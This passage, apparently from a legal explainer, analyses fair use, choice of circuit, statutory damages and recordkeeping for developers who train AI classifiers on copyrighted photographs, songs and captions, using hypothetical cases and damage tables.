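Sorting songs is a different purpose from listening to them, which favors the start-up under the first factor. But mood is a large part of what people want from music, so the start-up wants the musicians' expression, as the developer of a beauty grader wants the photographer's. The start-up also paid people to listen to pirated copies of the songs, and the labels can argue that it owed them payment for that listening.

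The start-up also pirated the works, and the closest precedent on that issue is Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*. He was harder on pirated downloads than Judge Chhabria was, and under his approach much would depend on whether the start-up kept the files after it had finished with them.

Songs are highly creative, so the second factor favours the labels. A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, so the music publishers may sue as well.

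The third factor weighs more heavily against this developer than against the other three. Researchers have trained music classifiers on 30-second clips for more than twenty years, so the start-up would have to show that using whole songs made its predictions noticeably better. It may never have tested this.

A mood label doesn't replace a song, but the start-up avoided buying 50,000 recordings, which at about a dollar each is a $50,000 loss in the ordinary market for music. The record labels can claim that loss without raising the circularity problem. Lemley also expects training licences to become normal in the music industry.

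A judge would probably find that the training was fair use but the downloading was not. The start-up has perhaps a one in three chance of escaping all liability.

Buying the recordings would reverse that. A start-up that bought CDs and copied them for training would be in much the same position as Anthropic with its scanned books, and would have about a three in four chance of winning. A streaming subscription would be a poor substitute, because saving the songs might require getting past an access control.

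### Where the owner sues

A copyright owner can normally sue a company in the state where the company is incorporated. Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. The rival agency in Case C should sue there if it can, because the trial judge would have to follow the ROSS ruling. The agency being sued would prefer the Ninth Circuit, where the court in *Connectix* found fair use even though the copying led to a competing product, although *Warhol* has weakened that decision.

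Suing in Delaware would help the photographer in Case A less than she might expect, because the Third Circuit's ruling on building codes is also binding there and favours a copier with a distinct purpose. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges in that case pointed to a 2023 ruling for fair use by the federal appeals court in Washington, in a suit by the same standards organisation. Judges do draw on rulings from other circuits when the facts are similar. In the Ninth Circuit she would face *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*, both about pictures.

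The Fourth Circuit would be the most favorable for the essay company. In the Second Circuit, the company could rely on *HathiTrust*, but the plaintiffs could cite *Texaco*. The outcome of Case D might depend on which judge in San Francisco heard it.

A developer who expects a lawsuit can sometimes sue first and ask a court to declare that its copying is fair use. Judges may dismiss or transfer such a suit if they think the developer filed first only to get a friendlier court.

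### What losing costs

An owner who wins can claim actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the work. For the photographer in Case A, that might come to four cents and a small share of the price of a detector. Alternatively, a court can award statutory damages without proof of harm. Section 504 of the U.S. Code (2025) sets these at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the owner proves the infringement was wilful.

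The number of works matters far more than the number of copies. According to the official notes published with the section on GovInfo, the range applies however many acts of infringement a case involves. The six or more copies a developer makes of one photograph therefore lead to one award. If a developer and its labelling contractor are liable together, they owe that one award between them.

Suppose a court finds that a developer infringed 10,000 separately registered works. At the minimum, it owes:

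10,000 × $750 = $7.5 million

At the two to four cents that Freepik charged, a licence for 10,000 pictures would have cost $200 to $400.

| Works counted | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 (wilful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 500 | $375,000 | $15 million | $75 million |
| 10,000 | $7.5 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| 50,000 | $37.5 million | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

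Few developers would face the bottom row, because many owners don't register their works in time. The legal commentary *Statutory Damages* lists timely registration as a requirement for an award. The owner must generally have registered the work before the copying began, though a newly published work has a three-month grace period. The same rule applies to recovering lawyers' fees. If the owners of only 500 of the 50,000 photographs in Case A had registered in time, the company's minimum exposure would be $375,000, and the owners of the other 49,500 would struggle to find a lawyer. The *Bartz* settlement covered only a fraction of the pirated files, partly because it excluded books that weren't registered in time.

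Stock agencies and record labels do register their works. A photographer can put up to 750 pictures in one application, so a careful professional can preserve these claims cheaply.

Section 504 also counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. CCIA and others (2008), a group of technology and consumer organisations, said this is because the owner markets a compilation as one work even if it has many components. They were opposing a bill that would have loosened the rule, and Congress passed the bill later that year without that change.

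The rule could keep statutory damages low in Case C. If the rival sells access to its captions only as part of one database, copying 200,000 of them might lead to a single award of at most $150,000. The rival would do better to claim its lost profits and ask for an injunction. The same question is open in ROSS. The Third Circuit describes a registered copyright in Westlaw and its content, including the headnotes. If Westlaw is one compilation, copying the 2,243 headnotes might lead to a single award. If each headnote counts separately, the range is about $1.7 million to $336 million. The Third Circuit treated each headnote as a complete work when it weighed the third factor. That doesn't settle the question, because under the notes to section 504 the parts of a compilation can be independent works for other purposes.

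A developer can't reduce the damages by compiling the works itself. In 2006 the Second Circuit held that someone who put separately issued songs on unauthorised discs owed an award for each song, not for each disc. A training set assembled from 10,000 people's photographs still counts as 10,000 works.

Courts disagree about how to count the works in a collection that the owner assembled. The Second Circuit looks at how the owner issued the works, so an album sold only as an album counts once. The Ninth Circuit asks whether each part has its own economic value, and in 2023 it counted 2,700 of a studio's photographs of houses separately, although the studio had registered them as a database. If the 50,000 recordings in Case D came from 4,000 albums, the minimum damages would be $3 million counting albums and $37.5 million counting recordings. Most songs are now sold individually, which makes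 the larger figure more likely everywhere.

Within the range, the amount is hard to predict because either side can ask for a jury. In the 1990s a judge ordered the television-station owner Elvin Feltner to pay $8.8 million for broadcasting 440 episodes without a licence. He won the right to a jury at the Supreme Court, and the jury raised the award to $31.68 million. In 2009 a Boston jury ordered a student who had shared 30 songs online to pay $22,500 per song. At that rate the start-up in Case D would owe $1.1 billion.

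A developer who reasonably believed that its copying was fair has a good defence against a claim of wilful infringement. The developers in Cases A and B could cite a line of appeals court decisions to support that belief. The agency in Case C would struggle to make this argument in the Third Circuit for anything it copied after September 2026, and the start-up could hardly claim that it thought the pirate site was a lawful seller.

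The minimum falls to $200 a work if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing. This seldom helps a company, because a defendant who had access to copies with a copyright notice normally can't use that argument to reduce damages. Bibas rejected it in ROSS's case, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The court must cancel statutory damages for employees of non-profit schools, libraries and archives who reasonably believed that their copying was fair.

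### What a developer should keep

Good records make a case cheaper and easier to win. A developer can't create most of them afterwards, so it should keep evidence on five points.

1. The purpose of the classifier. The best evidence is a dated plan, from before the first download, that says what the model will do and who will use it. Advertisements and executives' messages count too. ROSS's own advertisements did a good deal of Thomson Reuters' work.
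2. The source of every file: its web address, the date, the site's terms and instructions to scrapers on that day, and any receipt or licence. The developer should also note why it didn't license or make its own examples, with the quotes it received. For Case D, a folder of receipts would be worth more than any argument about transformation.
3. What the developer and the model retained. This means a log of which files the developer deleted and which it kept for testing, and the results of memorisation tests, especially on rare pictures. Once the developer expects a lawsuit it must stop deleting, because a judge who finds that it destroyed evidence on purpose can tell the jury to assume the worst.
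4. What users see. The developer should save the output format of every version it sold, and a list of anyone who received the parameters. In Case B, one release that opened whole novels for a month could cost more than all the others.
5. Competition with the owners. Useful records include who the customers are, what they used before, and whether any of them used to buy the copied works. Owners need such figures as well, as the publisher of the building standards found. A developer who can show that the owner lost no customers shouldn't leave the judge to guess.
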